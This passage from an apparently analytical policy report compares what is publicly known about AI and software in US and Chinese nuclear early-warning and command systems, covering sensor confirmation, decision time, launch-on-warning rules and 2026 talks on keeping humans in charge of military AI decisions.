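The growth of the arsenal also weakens the case for secrecy, though less than critics tend to suggest. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If, as in the earlier hypothetical case of a state with 300 warheads, a first strike destroyed 97 per cent of the force and interceptors stopped another 20 warheads, none would get through from a force of 620, but ten would from a force of 1,000. On these assumptions, China has reason to fear for its deterrent today but would have less in 2030. Secrecy also does little to protect the missiles in silos, because American analysts already know where the silos are.

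Critics also say that Beijing is not open about its nuclear forces. The white paper blames American policy for "severe threats" to stability, but the Arms Control Association finds that it neither officially acknowledges China's build-up nor explicitly explains it. The U.S. Department of Defense says that Beijing repeats its no-first-use promise when others ask about transparency. That promise concerns when China would use nuclear weapons and does not cover how China checks a warning.

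A false alarm in a Chinese command centre would be just as dangerous whoever caused China's nuclear expansion, though Beijing may be right that American missile defence and targeting drove it.

### What would allow a ranking

Promises of human control are not enough to compare countries' systems. Experts consulted by NTI (2025), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, were concerned that a human in the loop might be necessary but insufficient. Saalman recommends comparing what AI does in each country's systems, because technical and industry reports cover this more evenly than official policies do. A ranking would need at least the following facts.

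| Fact | Public record on the United States | Public record on China |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that software performs | Merges air defence data at NORAD; STRATCOM wants tools for analysis and planning | Research, proposals and procurement notices, but no official account |
| Independent confirmation of an attack | Two kinds of sensor | No published rule |
| Time left for human review | Less than 10 minutes for the president, on some estimates | American estimates of when the first alert arrives, but no account of the later steps |
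| Rules for launch on warning | Option deliberately kept open | No published rule; the Pentagon thinks China is building the capability |
| Errors in realistic tests | No published results | No published results |
| Ability to find the other side's nuclear forces | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |

No public source gives the time China's forces need to carry out an order, and that time affects how long officers and leaders have to check a warning and decide. Suppose China's command centre receives an alert four minutes after launch, and its forces need five minutes to carry out an order. Officers and leaders would then have 21 minutes if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and six if it takes 15. If the forces need ten minutes instead of five, the time to check and decide on a 15-minute missile falls from six minutes to one.

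Richter and Tom suggest three signs outsiders could look for to judge whether China keeps its warnings independent: merged data is used only to advise officers, each type of sensor has its own algorithm, and leaders publicly discuss false alarms. They found few of these signs. The same tests would work for the new American system, whose designers also plan to combine data from many satellites and radars.

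Even a complete table might not show which country is the main source of risk. One country could be better at finding its rival's missiles, which endangers crisis stability, while the rival has weaker checks on false alarms. Anyone choosing between them would have to say how much each danger counts.

Recent diplomacy may provide a place to exchange some of these facts. The Pentagon's 2025 report said that China had shown no willingness to advance talks on nuclear risk, apart from affirming human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026), the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risk.

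Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds broader than the Lima agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent was speaking in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The two governments could begin by telling each other how many independent sensors must confirm an attack, which would not reveal where any launcher is.
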